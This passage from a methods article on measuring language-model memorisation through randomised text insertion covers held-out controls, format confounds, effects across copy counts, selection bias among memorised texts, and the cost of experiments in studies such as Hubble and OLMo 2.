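| Source | Average gain of held-out documents, in nats per token |
|---|---|
| arXiv papers | 0.0421 |
| Wikipedia pages | 0.0107 |
| StackExchange posts | 0.0066 |

Inserting an arXiv paper once had an effect of 0.0232, and the papers left out gained almost twice that much. ArXiv papers made up 90% of the inserted tokens, and the treated model had probably become better at predicting such papers in general. Hardware and software differences between the two runs may also have contributed.

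Without the held-out partners, a researcher would have seen the inserted arXiv papers gain about 0.065 and attributed all of it to exposure, overestimating the effect by a factor of almost three. Using partners from the wrong source does not solve the problem. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 arXiv papers that neither model had seen with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials.

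The same problem can affect any study that compares the same text across two models. Wei and colleagues found that their perturbed models assigned a higher probability than the standard models did to biographies that were never inserted. In Hubble, it is therefore safer to compare inserted and uninserted biographies within the perturbed model.

### Partners in different formats

For 278 further pairs, Banaei and colleagues inserted arXiv papers as text derived from LaTeX source but measured the held-out partners as text derived from PDF files. The control model, which had seen neither group, separated the two with an AUC of 0.84. When the researchers used the same format for both partners, the AUC was close to chance, at 0.48 for LaTeX and 0.47 for PDF.

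Randomisation balances properties that the texts have before the coin flip, but not differences the researcher introduces afterwards. A memorisation study could introduce such a difference by measuring inserted texts with their headers and controls without them. Comparing the two groups in a model trained on neither would reveal this, and a text-only classifier might too.

### From one copy to 32

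Banaei and colleagues also inserted some arXiv papers more than once, with about 100 pairs at each count from 2 to 16 and 40 pairs at 32.

| Copies | Effect, in nats per token | Rise in typical token probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0232 | 2% |
| 2 | 0.0396 | 4% |
| 4 | 0.0802 | 8% |
| 8 | 0.1593 | 17% |
| 16 | 0.3281 | 39% |
| 32 | 0.7258 | 107% |

The effect is almost exactly proportional to the number of copies, but the trend cannot continue indefinitely because loss cannot fall below zero. At this rate, a paper with a starting loss of 2.5 nats per token would reach zero after about 110 copies.

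*Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) also found that a ninth exact copy of a passage was detectable even when the training data already contained eight. The advantage was 0.74, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

For OLMo 2, Banaei and colleagues measured probability and did not test recitation. A paper with a starting loss of 2.5 would still have a loss of about 1.8 with 32 copies, so the model would probably fail to recite most of it. The results are therefore compatible with Carlini and colleagues' finding that extraction rises with the logarithm of the number of copies.

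The time of insertion made little difference to the final effect. Documents inserted before update 4,000 had an early peak of 0.0843, of which 21% survived, and those inserted after update 20,000 peaked at 0.0217, of which 82% survived, leaving about 0.018 in both cases. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell to zero during this stage, so later documents had a smaller initial effect, but this was offset because the model had less time to forget them. In Hubble the learning rate fell only to a tenth of its peak, which may be why late insertion led to more memorisation there.

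### Exposure is random, memorisation is not

These researchers controlled which texts a model saw, but they could not assign which ones it would memorise. Sorting the inserted texts into memorised and non-memorised groups can make the groups unequal again.

Suppose a researcher randomly assigns 1,000 texts to appear 16 times in the training data and another 1,000 to be left out. Half of each group is predictable text. Among the texts that appear 16 times, the model reproduces 60% of the predictable ones and 20% of the rest.

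| Group | Predictable | Unpredictable | Share predictable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 copies | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 16 copies, all | 500 | 500 | 50% |
| 16 copies, memorised | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| 16 copies, non-memorised | 200 | 400 | 33% |

The comparison between texts with 16 copies and texts with none is balanced. Among the texts with 16 copies, however, the memorised and non-memorised ones have a standardised difference of 0.92 in predictability. Huang and colleagues show that selection by predictability happens in practice, since models memorised shuffled sequences less well than unshuffled ones at equal exposure.

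Comparing memorised texts that were repeated different numbers of times is also misleading. If the model recites 20% of the predictable texts and 2% of the others at four copies, 91% of the memorised texts are predictable. If it recites 95% of the predictable texts and 80% of the others at 64 copies, the share is 54%. A difference in activity between these two memorised groups could come from predictability instead of repetition.

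Estimating the effect of memorisation from the random assignment alone requires assuming that exposure affects activity only through recitation. This assumption is doubtful, because a single copy changed the probabilities in OLMo 2, and recitation usually requires far more repetition. Suppose average activity is 0.2 higher with 16 copies than with none, and the model recites 40% of the texts with 16 copies and none of the rest. Dividing 0.2 by 0.4 gives an effect of 0.5 per memorised text. But if familiarity raised activity by 0.1 in every text with 16 copies, recited or not, the correct figure would be 0.25.

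### Matching again within an exposure level

A researcher who wants to compare memorised with non-memorised text therefore has to match a second time:

1. Keep only texts with the same number of copies, inserted during the same part of training.
2. Apply the prefix test.
3. Match the memorised texts with non-memorised ones on source, token frequency, position in the document and difficulty.
4. Compare activity in the exposed model, then repeat the comparison in the unexposed one.

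The unexposed model measures difficulty better than earlier options because it trained on nearly the same data without the inserted texts. It can also be used to check for differences that exposure didn't cause. If memorised texts have 0.6 more activity than their controls in the exposed model and 0.2 more in the unexposed one, then 0.2 of the 0.6 difference existed without exposure.

Subtracting that 0.2 makes sense only if the layer has the same function in both models. This is more plausible for two continuations of one checkpoint, as in the studies of Pythia and OLMo 2, than for the Hubble models, which were trained separately from the start.

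Borkar and colleagues used a similar design without random assignment. They removed near-duplicates from their fine-tuning data before matching on difficulty, so repetition of whole sequences could explain little of the memorisation. The groups still differed in how much they overlapped with other training text, so researchers who match within an exposure level may need to match on that overlap too.

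The number of suitable controls depends on how many copies of each text were inserted. For passages from little-known books, the largest Hubble model's loss separated texts with 16 copies from unseen ones with an AUC of 0.73, and the AUC rose to 0.996 at 64 copies. Few texts with 64 copies still have a loss similar to that of unseen text, so intermediate numbers of copies are probably best for finding enough of both memorised and non-memorised texts.

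Texts with 0 copies also need the prefix test. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an experiment designed to show that models can complete text they have never seen verbatim, and their model completed 74.4% of the sequences. That rate is not typical of held-out text, but the result shows that having zero exact copies does not guarantee a non-memorised control.

### Cost, size and placement

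Hubble took about 200,000 hours of computing time on A100 chips. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens took 1,130 hours, and training one with 8 billion parameters took 7,620. Continuing from an existing checkpoint takes less computing time, but the model has already learned from most of its data by that point.

Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed per experiment by running ten experiments in one training run, changing 1.8% of the tokens. They tested for interactions between the experiments and found negligible effects. Wei and colleagues likewise found little interference between books, biographies and test questions. But the gains of held-out arXiv papers suggest that texts of the same kind can affect one another, so each experiment still needs its own held-out texts.

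These studies also trained only small models, with at most 8 billion parameters. Wei and colleagues found that their larger models needed fewer copies of a text to memorise it.

Inserted text appears in training data differently from naturally repeated text. Wei and colleagues placed each text whole between two documents. Banaei and colleagues started each document at the beginning of a training chunk and measured it in the same position, which may make exposure easier to detect. A naturally repeated licence notice appears within many different pages, often with small changes.

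Inserting text does not guarantee that the model learns it. OLMo's training software ignores chunks with certain repetitive patterns, so two documents that Banaei and colleagues inserted once each had no effect on training. The researchers kept both in the analysis, which preserves the random assignment.

These studies inserted a text at most 256 times, whereas M4 in the worked example has 40,000 copies. If memorisation depends on a text's share of the corpus, 256 copies in 100 billion tokens are equivalent to 768 in a 300-billion-token run, about a fiftieth of M4's count. Experimenters could insert more copies, but the model might then recite every inserted text, leaving no control for M4.
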